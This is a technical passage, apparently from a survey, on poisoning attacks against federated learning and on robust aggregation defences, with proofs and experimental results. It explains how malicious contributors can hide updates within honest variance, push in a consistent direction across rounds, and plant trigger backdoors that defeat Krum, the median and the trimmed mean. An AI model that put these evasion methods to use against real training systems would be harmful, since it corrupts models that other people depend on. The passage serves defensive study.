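| Krum | 1 | 1 | 66% | 20% |

(The losses must be relative to the original 59.6%, since a model at that level cannot lose 66 percentage points.)

Plain averaging, which offers no protection against a single large update, did best. The more honest data a rule discarded, the worse it did. Averaging dilutes ten malicious values with 41 honest ones. The trimmed mean in these experiments kept the values nearest the median. Ten identical values one standard deviation above the honest mean raise the median, so the rule keeps them and drops low honest values instead. If the honest values are normally distributed, this moves the result by about 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 under averaging. Krum applies only one contributor's update, so if it picks a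 malicious one, the model takes the entire shift. Even when only 5% of contributors were malicious, accuracy under Krum fell by a third.

The rules came out in the same order on the digits, with 12 malicious contributors and a shift of 1.5.

Attackers can also plant a backdoor while staying within normal variation. In a second set of experiments, the 12 malicious contributors kept their updates within 0.2 standard deviations of the honest average and trained the model to give a chosen answer whenever an image had a bright square in its corner. On CIFAR-10 the trigger worked on 81% of images under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, but on only 7% under averaging. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 4 to 8 points under the three robust rules. On the digits the trigger worked at least 99.9% of the time under those rules, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than one point.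 Averaging was not always safer, since in another run on the digits with a larger shift, the trigger worked every time under averaging too.

The conference reviewers criticised the evidence because these models were small. One wrote that a few small datasets with a single arrangement of contributors could not validate an attack. Another noted that the paper didn't say whether the 12 malicious contributors had used only their own data, so the experiments might not support the claim that the attack needs no outside knowledge. The published version adds a harder dataset, CIFAR-100. Baruch and colleagues report that fewer than 25% of contributors could again cut accuracy by 50% on this dataset, but that a backdoor also reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

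DRACO is a defence that has several contributors calculate the same gradients so that the server can check their answers against each other. It doesn't rely on malicious updates looking unusual, so the argument about variance doesn't apply to it. However, the server must decide who calculates what, which is impossible when the data never leave people's phones.

### Close to the honest average but pointing the wrong way

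Guarantees for the median and Krum limit how far the combined update can lie from the honest average. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) argues that they should instead ensure that the inner product of the combined update and the honest gradient is not negative, because training makes progress only if the two point broadly the same way. An attack that makes the inner product negative is called an inner-product manipulation.

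The smallest example has three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two malicious contributors send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which is an honest value and only 0.2 from the honest average, but has the wrong sign. An example for Krum has six honest values between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.22, and three malicious contributors who all send −0.1. Krum selects −0.1 because the three malicious values are identical and close to the lowest honest values.

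Such reversals become easier as training goes on, because the honest gradient shrinks towards zero as the model approaches a minimum but the noise does not. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta prove that, with 13 honest contributors and 12 malicious ones, malicious values can make the median point against the honest gradient on average once every parameter's true gradient is smaller than 0.29 standard deviations. A model in continual training is likely to spend much of its time in that condition, since it has already learned most of what it can from a typical round of data.

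They confirmed the effect on CIFAR-10 with 25 contributors, where the malicious ones sent the average of the honest updates, reversed and rescaled. Long reversed updates defeated the median, and short ones defeated Krum. Earlier tests had missed this. Blanchard and colleagues had tried only a very long reversed update against Krum, which Krum rejects. Yin and colleagues had tested the median with mislabelled data, which probably scatters malicious values on both sides of the honest ones. The new tests assumed a strong attacker, though, with 12 of the 25 contributors malicious in the median tests and 11 in the Krum tests.

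*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both attacks as the honest average plus a multiple of some vector. For *A Little Is Enough*, the vector is built from the standard deviations, and for inner-product manipulation it is the honest average reversed. In that paper's experiments, inner-product manipulation adds 1.1 times the reversed average, which leaves an update a tenth as long as the honest average and pointing in the opposite direction. By the distance calculation above, this update would look more typical than an honest one whenever the honest gradient is shorter than about 0.9σ√d, as it will be late in training.

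These attacks differ in how their pushes combine over time. A reversed gradient changes direction whenever the honest gradient does, so it can slow learning but does not push the model toward a fixed target.

### Pushes that cancel each other

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, argue that many earlier attacks lost most of their effect because later pushes undid earlier ones. Malicious contributors all pushed the model in the same direction within a round, but that direction changed from round to round.

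To show this, they measured the flipping rate of two attacks on a digit recogniser protected by the trimmed mean. The flipping rate is the share of parameters for which a malicious update's sign differs from its sign in the previous round. The Fang attack is designed to move the combined update in each round as far as possible from where it would otherwise have been. MPAF always pushes the current model towards one fixed random model, so its push on a parameter reverses whenever the parameter overshoots its value in that fixed model.

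MPAF's flipping rate never fell below 35%. The Fang attack's rate was about 10% for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, when the model made many errors. It later rose, staying above 40% for roughly the last 1,500 rounds, and the model recovered.

The arithmetic of steady and random pushes shows how much this matters. Suppose each push on a parameter has size b and its sign flips between rounds with probability p, independently each time. Over a large number of rounds T, the pushes typically add up to about

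b√(T(1 − p)/p)

With p = 0.5 this is b√T, the result for random pushes. Over 1,500 rounds, the total is about 47b with a flipping rate of 40%, about 116b with a rate of 10%, and 1,500b if the direction never changes.

PoisonedFL, the attack that Xie, Fang and Gong built on this observation, starts by choosing at random whether to push each parameter up or down. Every malicious contributor follows this pattern in every round, varying only the size of the pushes. Any pattern will do if it moves the model far enough, because the aim is to ruin the model's accuracy. Xie, Fang and Gong checked separately that an accurate model becomes little better than guessing when it moves a long way in a random direction. Six different random patterns also gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

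### A fixed direction against eight defences

The PoisonedFL tests simulated 1,200 genuine contributors and 240 fake ones, which would be a large share of fakes for a real service with millions of users. The server selected a tenth of all contributors in each round. The attacker saw only the models that the server sends to everyone, and did not know the defence or the genuine contributors' data or updates. Training ran for 6,000 to 10,000 rounds, far longer than in most such experiments.

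Four of the eight defences were Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and norm clipping, with the clipping limit set at the average length of the genuine updates. FLTrust weights each update by how well it agrees with one the server calculates on its own small, clean dataset. FLAME groups contributors' models by the angles between them and discards suspicious groups. FLCert trains a separate model on each of ten groups of contributors and combines the models' predictions by vote. FLDetector looks for contributors whose updates are inconsistent over time.

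The next table gives the percentage of test inputs that the final model got wrong on two of the five datasets. MNIST has ten classes, so guessing gives an error of about 90%. Purchase, a set of shopping records, has 100 classes.

| Defence | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, *A Little Is Enough* | MNIST, PoisonedFL | Purchase, no attack | Purchase, PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2.1 | 2.3 | 75.3 | 11.1 | 73.6 |
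| Median | 4.7 | 4.3 | 86.5 | 16.7 | 70.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1 | 2.8 | 88.7 | 8.4 | 53.9 |
| Norm clipping | 2.3 | 2.5 | 90.3 | 8.3 | 70.7 |
| FLTrust | 3.4 | 3.4 | 88.7 | 21.5 | 67.3 |
| FLAME | 2.9 | 2.6 | 88.6 | 12.3 | 28.1 |
| FLCert | 3.3 | 2.8 | 88.1 | 18.3 | 43.6 |
| FLDetector | 4.7 | 6.7 | 90.0 | 16.7 | 99.4 |

The other three datasets were FashionMNIST (clothing images), CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits). With plain averaging as a ninth method, there were 45 combinations of method and dataset. PoisonedFL raised the error in all of them, by between 16 and 91 percentage points, and in 29 it left the model's accuracy close to that of random guessing or worse.

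Xie, Fang and Gong also tested seven earlier attacks, and gave five of them access to every genuine update. PoisonedFL did more damage than any of the seven in 32 of the 40 combinations of dataset and defence. In six others, PoisonedFL and at least one earlier attack both reduced the model to guessing. An earlier attack did better in the remaining two. On Purchase with the trimmed mean, the Fang attack reached an error of 70% and PoisonedFL 54%. The gap was smaller on FEMNIST with FLDetector, where an earlier attack reached 95% and PoisonedFL 91%.

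The defences partly worked in each round. In the supplement to the 2025 version of the paper, Xie, Fang and Gong report that on Purchase about 32% of malicious updates got past Multi-Krum and 44% got past FLAME. The updates that got through all pushed the model in the same direction. Clipping limited each malicious update to the length of an average genuine one. One sixth of the contributors could then move the average by at most a sixth of that length per round, but over thousands of rounds this was enough for the attack to succeed. FLTrust gave malicious updates about the same weight as genuine ones.

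Against the median, the trimmed mean and clipping, enormous pushes in the fixed direction did about as much harm as restrained ones, because these rules cap an update's effect however large the update is. Restraint did matter against rules such as Multi-Krum that throw out whole updates. Varying the share of contributors selected in each round from 1% to 100% had almost no effect.

Self-cancellation does not explain all the results. *A Little Is Enough* barely changed the error rate on MNIST, although its shift from the honest average has the same sign in every round and so does not cancel. Its updates can still flip sign because the honest average does, but Xie, Fang and Gong measured flipping rates only for MPAF and the Fang attack. More likely, *A Little Is Enough* had little effect because they used a shift of only 0.74 standard deviations and a smaller share of malicious participants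 than Baruch and colleagues did, on a task where even a larger shift does limited harm.

Defences designed specifically against PoisonedFL also had limited success in tests. Scaling down the model's total accumulated change helped only a little. Methods that looked for the attack's regular sign pattern failed against a slightly less regular version. The attack's direction has to be consistent only on average, as with the attacker who pushes one way in 55% of rounds.

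### Shorter tests with different results

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) found PoisonedFL much less effective against some of the same defences. The tests used 20% malicious contributors and eight combinations of dataset and model. PoisonedFL reduced accuracy by 12 to 51 percentage points under the trimmed mean and by 8 to 38 under the median. Under Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME, the loss stayed below 9 points in 23 of 24 cases. The remaining case was a 20-point loss under Multi-Krum.

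Both papers used CIFAR-10, so their results can be set side by side. The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost to PoisonedFL.

| Defence | Xie, Fang and Gong, 10,000 rounds | Mouri and colleagues, 255 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 56 | 38 |
| Trimmed mean | 55 | 51 |
| Multi-Krum | 55 | 3 |
| FLTrust | 54 | 6 |
| FLAME | 43 | 9 |

The results may differ because of the length of the runs, since an attack that works by accumulation had about a fortieth of the time in the second set of tests. But Mouri and colleagues also used 50 contributors instead of 1,440, a different network, and data divided evenly among the contributors. An even split makes honest updates more alike, which helps any rule that rejects outliers. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences. A defence that holds in a short test is also weak evidence of what would happen over thousands of rounds.

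*A Little Is Enough* was more effective here than in the earlier comparison. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by 39 points under the trimmed mean, 22 under Multi-Krum and 62 under FLAME, doing more damage than PoisonedFL under both Multi-Krum and FLAME. On MNIST it lowered accuracy by between 7 and 11 points under the five defences in the table. The harm done by a within-variance attack therefore depends heavily on the task and the set-up, as the first experiments by Baruch and colleagues had suggested.

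Mouri and colleagues also showed that malicious contributors do not need to communicate. In their XFED attack, each one works alone, starting from its own honest update and adding a limited push in the opposite direction. Honest gradients tend to point in similar directions, so the opposing pushes do too, and they add up within the round. The attack lowered accuracy on MNIST by up to 81 points, even with a defence in place.

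FLTrust did best in these tests and kept the loss from every attack to about 12 points or less. Mouri and colleagues object that it needs clean data on the server, which federated learning is meant to avoid. In longer runs by Xie, Fang and Gong, however, a model with the same protection ended up misclassifying 89% of the digits.

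## Why a rule without memory leaves an error

The attacks described so far defeated particular aggregation rules, so a better rule might have stopped them. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can do so completely if it judges each round on its own. For every such rule there is a training problem on which the model's expected loss stays above the minimum by an amount of order

δσ²/μ

however long the training lasts, provided there are enough contributors. As before, δ is the fraction of contributors who are malicious and μ is the curvature of the loss. The variance σ² measures how widely one honest contributor's gradient scatters around the true gradient. "Of order" means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

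### Rules that treat contributors as interchangeable

The proof (Theorem II in the paper) covers all permutation-invariant algorithms. An algorithm is permutation-invariant if shuffling the proposals among the contributors, with a different shuffle in every round, never changes the resulting model. In the bus example, the median morning value is 3.4 whether commuter 1 or commuter 6 sent the 2.1. Averaging, norm clipping, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all have this property, except in how they break ties.

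Every memoryless rule belongs to this class, because a contributor's name is useful only for linking what the same contributor sent in different rounds. Without such a record, "commuter 7" is an arbitrary label. (A rule that always followed commuter 3 would need no memory and would not be permutation-invariant, but the operator would need some outside reason to trust commuter 3.)

Some methods that remember earlier rounds are also in the class. For example, a server might average its last hundred combined updates. Shuffling the proposals would leave each of those updates unchanged, so the proof still applies. It also applies to centred clipping, a rule that Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, which limits how far each proposal may lie from the previous round's combined update. In their tests on CIFAR-10, centred clipping on its own lost accuracy to *A Little Is Enough*, as the older rules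 did. A server needs to remember who sent each proposal, which these methods do not do.

*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) lists several ways to get around the limit, including averaging updates in random groups and averaging each update with its nearest neighbours. Those two still treat contributors as interchangeable, so they cannot overcome the limit by themselves.

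### Two situations that look the same

Suppose that in each round, each of 600 commuters reports the morning bus's delay on one randomly chosen day. In the honest world, no commuter is malicious, and the bus is on time except on one day in 60, when it is an hour late. The best guess is the average delay, 1 minute. In the attacked world, the bus is always on time, so the best guess is 0. But 60 of the commuters are malicious, and in each round about ten of them falsely report an hour's delay.

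In both worlds the server receives about 590 reports of no delay and ten of a one-hour delay. If it cannot link reports from different rounds, it has no basis for choosing between 1 and 0, so any guess will be wrong in at least one world.

The general proof has the same structure, with a single parameter x. In the honest world the loss is ½μx² − Gx, which is lowest at x = G/μ. Each contributor's gradient is

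- μx − σ/√p, with probability p
- μx, otherwise

where G = σ√p. These gradients average μx − G, which is the true gradient, and their variance is σ²(1 − p), which is within the permitted σ². The rare large gradients carry all the information about where the minimum is.

In the attacked world the loss is ½μx², which is lowest at x = 0, and every honest gradient is exactly μx. The malicious contributors imitate the honest world's rare gradients. Each round they draw a random number with the same distribution as the number of rare gradients in that world, and that many of them send μx − σ/√p.

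The imitation fails only if a round calls for more than δn rare gradients, since there are only δn malicious contributors. The average number is pn. Karimireddy and colleagues set p = δ/6 to leave a wide margin, and show that if

δn ≥ 4(1 + ln t)

then with a probability of at least one half, the number stays within δn in all t rounds. Whenever it does, the server receives the same unordered data in both worlds and produces the same model. The two minima are G/μ apart, so the model must be at least half that distance from one of them. Its loss there exceeds the minimum by at least

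½μ(G/2μ)² = G²/(8μ) = pσ²/(8μ)

Since p is a fixed fraction of δ, this error is of order δσ²/μ. Accounting for the cases where the imitation fails changes only the constant factor.

### The size of the error in an example

With δ = 0.1, σ = 1 and μ = 0.01, the formula δσ²/μ gives 10, but the guaranteed error is much smaller once the constants are included. Here p is 1/60, each rare gradient differs from the common one by 7.7, and G is 0.129, so the two minima are 12.9 apart. With 600 contributors, a round has ten rare gradients on average and practically never more than 60.

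The next table shows where different rules would take the model after long training, ignoring the random wobble that a falling learning rate removes.

| Rule | Final x | Excess loss, honest world | Excess loss, attacked world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 12.9 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Median or Krum | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Clipping at half the length of the rare gradients | about 6.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

No permutation-invariant algorithm can keep the excess loss below about 0.21 in both worlds. With a very large number of contributors, p could be nearly δ instead of δ/6, and this lower bound would rise to 1.25.

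The median errs even in the honest world, where there is no attacker. The digit recogniser that learned only the two most common classes failed in the same way.

### A limit that does not grow with time

Karimireddy and colleagues write in several places that methods without history eventually "diverge", but their theorem establishes something milder, that the loss will not fall below a certain floor. The floor is finite whenever the curvature μ is above zero, but it rises as μ falls. In the example, δσ²/μ is 10 at μ = 0.01, 100 at μ = 0.001 and 1,000 at μ = 0.0001. However, a steady push takes longer to have its full effect where the curvature is low.

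Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, confirmed that the error levels off. They assign each aggregation rule a number κ such that the squared distance between the combined update and the honest average is at most κ times the honest variance. If honest contributors draw on the same data, the excess loss falls during training to order κσ²/μ. This holds for any loss that is steep enough wherever it is above its minimum, including the bowl.

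They also proved a matching lower bound by constructing a rule that makes the largest error its κ allows, in the same direction every round. The resulting drift keeps the model at that level permanently. This lower bound concerns the worst rule with a given κ, so a particular rule may do better, whereas the bound by Karimireddy and colleagues holds for every permutation-invariant algorithm.

The choice of rule can change these guarantees a great deal. With 10% of contributors malicious, no rule can have a κ below 0.125. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collects formulas that give a κ of 0.84 for the trimmed mean, 5.1 for the median and 6.75 for Krum. In the example, κσ²/μ is then 84, 506 and 675, compared with 12.5 for the best possible rule. These are proven limits for each rule, and the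 actual errors may be smaller.

### The limit within a single round

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a separate limit on how accurately any rule can combine one set of updates (Theorem III). If ρ² is the average squared distance between two honest updates, the squared error of the combined update is at least of order δρ² in the worst case.

The proof again compares two worlds. In one, all contributors are honest and each sends ρ/√δ with probability δ/2 and 0 otherwise, so the true average is ½ρ√δ. In the other, every honest contributor sends 0 and malicious ones supply the large values. The expected number of large values is δn/2, so at least half the time there are no more than δn, and the malicious contributors can supply them all. The two correct answers differ by ½ρ√δ, and the square of this difference is δρ²/4. (The theorem itself states δρ², without the quarter.)

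If σ = 1, the squared distance between two honest gradients averages 2, and with δ = 0.1 the two answers are 0.22 apart. Adding contributors would reduce the noise in a plain average, but it does not help here because the limit on the error depends only on the fraction of contributors who are malicious. If that fraction exceeds one half, the error has no limit.

The multi-round proof shows that malicious contributors can repeat such an error in the same direction every round. The steady-push formula from earlier, b²/(2μ), gives an excess loss of δσ²/(2μ) for a repeated error of b = σ√δ, which has the same form as the floor.

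Memory can reduce ρ, although the single-round limit still applies. Karimireddy and colleagues propose worker momentum for this purpose. Each contributor sends a running average of its gradients, and honest contributors' averages differ less from one another than their single gradients do.

### Reducing the noise

The floor is proportional to the noise variance, so larger batches lower it. If each contributor averages 100 examples per round instead of one, δσ²/μ falls from 10 to 0.1 in the example. Removing the floor requires batches that grow with the length of training. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, put the necessary size at about T examples per round for a run of T rounds. Ignoring constants, each contributor would then need 100 million gradients for a run of 10,000 rounds, compared with 10,000 at one example per round.

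Dorfman and colleagues found a much cheaper method. In each round the server tosses a coin until it comes up heads and calls the number of tosses J. Each contributor sends three gradients, averaged over 1, 2ᴶ⁻¹ and 2ᴶ examples. The server applies a robust rule to each of the three groups, which gives g₀, gᴶ⁻¹ and gᴶ, and then updates the model with

g₀ + 2ᴶ(gᴶ − gᴶ⁻¹)

It uses g₀ alone if 2ᴶ is larger than T. Each value of J occurs with probability 1/2ᴶ, which cancels the factor 2ᴶ in the average. The differences for successive values of J then add up, so the average update is the same as with the largest batch. For 10,000 rounds, the largest batch is 8,192 examples, but a contributor calculates only about 20 gradients per round on average. The drawback is that the update is noisier.

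This method carries nothing from one round to the next, yet Dorfman and colleagues prove that its error goes to zero as training continues. This result does not contradict the lower bound, which assumes that every gradient a contributor sends has the same noise variance. A large batch combines many gradients from one contributor within a round, much as memory combines them across rounds.

The floor also depends on the shape of the noise. The proof limits only the variance, so a rare honest gradient can lie 7.7 standard deviations from the others. If no honest gradient could lie further than V from the true one, the same two-world argument would give a floor of only δ²V²/μ, which is 1 instead of 10 when V = 1. Karimireddy and colleagues consider this limit unrealistic because it excludes even normally distributed noise. They add that extreme gradients are typical of language tasks.

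### The number of contributors

The condition δn ≥ 4(1 + ln t) is easy for a large service to meet. If 10% of contributors are malicious, it requires about 410 contributors for 10,000 rounds and about 600 for a million.

The condition is also stricter than necessary. The experiments by Baruch and colleagues, in which 12 of 51 contributors were malicious, satisfy it for only seven rounds. But with p = δ/6, more than 12 rare gradients would occur together in fewer than one round in ten million, so the two worlds would remain indistinguishable for any realistic length of training.

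The imitation fails in a very small group. If one of seven commuters is malicious, then p is 1/42, and in the honest world two or more commuters would report the rare delay in the same round about once every 90 rounds, which one malicious commuter cannot fake. A server that knew there was at most one attacker, and remembered the reports but not who sent them, could eventually tell the two worlds apart. The attacker could make the rare delay even rarer, but this would also reduce the drift.

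### Clean data on the server

The two worlds are indistinguishable only if the server has no information except what contributors send. In the bus example, an operator could check 60 days' delays independently. That check might not show which world is the real one, because even in the honest world there is a 36% chance that none of the 60 days has an hour's delay. With 600 days, that chance falls to about 1 in 24,000.

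*Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training method. The server keeps a small clean dataset and calculates whether a step along each proposed update would reduce the loss on that data. It discards the updates that would not, and gives more weight to those that reduce the loss more. The guarantee requires only one honest contributor, and the set of malicious contributors can change every round. The error from using a sample of N clean examples shrinks roughly as 1/N.

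The guarantee depends on how well the clean data represent everyone else's data. It covers this weighting method but not every defence that uses clean data. FLTrust, for example, did not stop PoisonedFL.

### Differences that memory cannot remove

The lower bound assumes that all honest contributors draw from the same data. Its proof needs only random noise, although *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) describes it as a result about contributors with different data. Differences in data raise the minimum error further, and Shi and colleagues show that this added error remains even when the noise is zero.

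Suppose that 60 of the 600 commuters board at a stop where the bus is always ten minutes late, while everyone else's bus is on time. The average delay is again 1 minute. A detailed record would show the same 60 people reporting ten minutes in every round, but the server couldn't use it to determine whether their bus was really late or they were malicious and it was always on time.

In Ruan and colleagues' analysis, this floor is of order κζ²/μ, where ζ² is the average squared difference between each honest contributor's true gradient and the mean of those gradients. Larger batches do not reduce the floor, because ζ² measures lasting differences between contributors. In tests with handwritten digits and no attacker, they gave 17 contributors very different data and large batches, and the robust rules still did noticeably worse than averaging the honest updates.

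### Names that stay the same

When honest contributors have the same kind of data, keeping a record of each contributor's reports lets us tell the honest world from the attacked one. In the example of the bus that is an hour late on one day in 60, each of the 600 commuters in the honest world would report the long delay about ten times over 600 rounds. In the attacked world, the 60 malicious commuters would each report it about 100 times, and the other 540 would never report it.

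Even with such a record, attackers can slow training. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) proves a lower bound for every algorithm, including those that track individual contributors. If the loss is strongly convex and the noise never exceeds 1, the excess loss after T rounds is at least of order δ²/(μT). With δ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, this is 0.0001 after 10,000 rounds. For a permutation-invariant algorithm, the corresponding lower bound is 1 and does not fall with time.

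A record helps only if the malicious contributors stay the same. If a different group could be malicious in each round, the false reports would be scattered at random over all 600 names, just as the true reports are in the honest world. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that their bound would then apply to every algorithm, with or without memory. They suggest registering all participants in advance, so that an attacker cannot keep returning under new names. The method of Dorfman and colleagues tolerates changes in who is malicious by varying the batch size, and the method of Molodtsov and colleagues does so by using clean data held by the server.

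## Momentum as a defence against steady pushes

With worker momentum, each contributor sends the server a running average of its own gradients instead of its latest gradient. This is a simple way to make aggregation take past gradients into account, because the contributors keep the history themselves. Averaging over time cancels much of the noise in honest contributors' gradients but doesn't shrink a steady push, so an attacker must push less to stay hidden.

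### A running average at each contributor

If gₜ is the gradient that a contributor calculates in round t, it sends

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁

starting from m₀ = 0. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. At β = 0.9 the latest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on. After 44 rounds the weights add up to 0.99. Momentum is common in ordinary training, where it speeds up learning. Here its purpose is to make honest contributors agree.

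Suppose the noise in each gradient has variance σ² and is independent from round to round. The variance of a weighted sum is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which gives

(1 − β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …)σ² = σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β)

If a malicious contributor adds the same amount to every gradient, the running average shifts by that amount too, because its weights sum to 1. Averaging therefore reduces the noise in the gradients but leaves the push at full size.

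| β | Honest variance left | Standard deviation left | Size of a push of one original standard deviation, in new ones | Average age of the gradients in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 rounds |
| 0.9 | 5.3% | 0.23 | 4.4 | 9 rounds |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.071 | 14 | 99 rounds |
| 0.999 | 0.05% | 0.022 | 45 | 999 rounds |

At β = 0.9, the honest updates agree as closely as if every contributor had used a batch 19 times as large, with no extra gradients to compute. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that the running average lags behind the true gradient, because old gradients were computed on earlier versions of the model.

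*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) analyses this trade-off. Raising β brings honest contributors' averages closer to one another but moves their common average further from the true gradient. The proof sets β = √(1 − 24ηL), where η is the learning rate and L limits how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters move. With a low learning rate, the model moves little between rounds, so old gradients stay accurate for longer and β can be closer to 1.

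### How small a hidden push has to be

The earlier distance calculation for within-variance attacks needs only one change. Write r for (1 − β)/(1 + β), the share of the variance that remains. In a model with d parameters, the squared distance between two honest updates falls from 2dσ² to

2rdσ²

A malicious contributor who sends the honest average plus a shift of z original standard deviations in every parameter lies at a squared distance of about

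dσ²(r + z²)

from an honest update. This is the smaller of the two only if z is below √r. Without momentum the limit was 1. It falls to 0.23 at β = 0.9 and to 0.07 at β = 0.99. An attacker who kept using a shift of one standard deviation at β = 0.9 would be about ten times as far from honest updates, in squared distance, as they are from one another.

A malicious contributor can send any numbers it likes, so it doesn't have to calculate a running average. It can also measure the new, smaller spread among honest contributors and shrink its shift to stay hidden within it. Momentum therefore does not expose every attacker, but it limits how much a hidden one can do. In the earlier bowl example, a push of 0.1 per round moved the model a distance of 10 and raised the loss by 0.5. If the attacker has to shrink the push in proportion to the honest spread, β = 0.9 reduces the distance to 2.3 and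 the excess loss to 0.026.

### Why the server can't do the averaging afterwards

A server could instead combine the raw gradients and then take a running average of the results. With plain averaging, the order makes no difference, because averaging over contributors and then over time gives the same result as averaging over time first. The order does matter for the median, Krum and the other robust rules. When the server applies one of these rules to the noisy gradients of a single round, the result contains an error, and later averaging doesn't remove the error if it points the same way every round.

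In the earlier example, the bus is an hour late on one day in 60 in the honest world and always on time in the attacked one. The right guess is 1 minute in the honest world and 0 in the attacked one, but the median report is 0 in every round of both. A server that averages a hundred of these medians still gets 0, which is wrong in the honest world.

Now suppose each commuter sends a running average with β = 0.99. In the honest world, these averages have a mean of 1 minute, a standard deviation of about half a minute, and a median of about 0.9. In the attacked world, all 540 honest commuters send 0, so the median is 0 whatever the others send. The median is now nearly right in both worlds.

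The memory has to be long enough to include the rare events, though. At β = 0.9, the typical honest commuter last had an hour's delay about 41 rounds ago. That delay now has almost no weight, so the median is only about 0.1.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argued for moving momentum from the server to the contributors. They say their method increases the variance of the updates, which seems to contradict the calculation above. The results differ in scale because the traditional formula, mₜ = gₜ + βmₜ₋₁, omits the factor 1 − β. At β = 0.9, it makes the noise 2.3 times as large but a steady gradient ten times as large, so the noise again shrinks by a factor of 4.4 relative to the gradient. They identify this ratio of noise to gradient as the main weakness of earlier defences.

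All this assumes that the same contributors keep returning. A phone that takes part two or three times has almost nothing to average.

### Centred clipping

Ordinary norm clipping measures each update's length from zero, so the limit has to be as large as an honest update. In the seven-commuter example, that meant a limit of 7, although most honest proposals were within 2 or 3 of one another. Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed alongside momentum, measures from an estimate of the honest average, so the limit only has to cover the differences between honest updates.

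The server starts from a reference point v, normally the combined update of the previous round. It subtracts v from each contributor's update, shrinks any difference longer than a radius τ down to τ, averages the differences and adds the result to v:

v_new = v + (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

The server can repeat the step with v_new as the reference point.

Suppose the previous round's combined update was (4.4, 2.2) and the radius is 3. All six honest proposals lie within 3 of that point, so the server leaves them unchanged. The malicious proposal, (−40, 30), is 52.4 away, so the server shrinks its difference, (−44.4, 27.8), to length 3, which gives (−2.5, 1.6). The seven differences average (−0.7, 0.1), so the new combined update is (3.7, 2.3). That is 0.4 from the honest average of (4.0, 2.0), compared with 1.4 when clipping from zero. Further passes would settle 0.5 from the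 honest average, where the six honest differences and the clipped malicious one sum to zero.

The previous combined update is a good starting point because momentum makes updates change slowly. A poor starting point would waste the radius, since the server would clip honest updates merely for being far from it. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that l passes leave a squared error of at most

(9.7δ)ˡ · 3E₀ + 4000δρ²

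where E₀ is the squared error of the starting point and ρ² is the average squared distance between two honest updates. The first part shrinks with each pass only if fewer than about 10% of contributors are malicious. The constant 4,000 makes the second part almost useless as a numerical guarantee: with δ = 0.1 it allows a squared error 400 times ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues say that they did not try to reduce the constants, and in practice one pass was often enough.

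Centred clipping doesn't compare contributors with each other, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to their number, whereas Krum's grows with the square of that number. Its inventors say it is also compatible with secure aggregation.

Farhadkhani and colleagues object that the rule needs information the server rarely has. Choosing τ requires knowing how noisy the gradients are and how large the error is at the starting point. They also consider the 10% limit far too low, since other rules can work with up to half.

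### What the theory guarantees

The convergence result of Karimireddy and colleagues (Theorem VI) does not depend on centred clipping. It covers worker momentum with any rule whose squared error is at most cδρ² for some constant c. Let Δ be the amount by which the starting loss exceeds the minimum. With suitable settings, the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most

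16 √[ (σ²(1 + cδn)/(nT)) · (10LΔ + 3cδσ²) ] + 32LΔ/T + 20σ²(1 + cδn)/(nT)

A gradient of zero means that the model has reached a flat point of the loss, which for a bowl is the minimum.

The square root term matters most in a long run because it falls as 1/√T, while the other two terms fall as 1/T. Its first factor is σ²(1/n + cδ)/T. The 1/n comes from ordinary sampling noise, which averages out with more contributors. The cδ comes from the malicious contributors and stays the same however many people join. In the second factor, 10LΔ reflects how far training has to go, and 3cδσ² comes from the early rounds, when the running averages cover few rounds. Outside the square root, 32LΔ/T would be present even without noise, and the last term is a remnant of the noise that soon fades.

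Every term goes to zero as T grows, so the permanent error that limits rules without memory is gone. Malicious contributors can still slow training. If 10% of 600 contributors are malicious, 1/n + δ is 61 times 1/n, so, ignoring constants, reaching the same accuracy takes about 61 times as many rounds as it would with no attacker.

The settings matter for a model that trains indefinitely. The theorem chooses the learning rate and β for a run of known length, with 1 − β = 8Lη and both sides shrinking roughly as 1/√T. If the operator holds β fixed, the proof leaves a term of

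10cδ(1 − β)σ²

that does not fall with time. Momentum at a fixed β therefore lowers the floor without removing it. Pushing β ever closer to 1 would remove it, but the learning rate has to fall too, and the model would then respond ever more slowly to real changes in the world.

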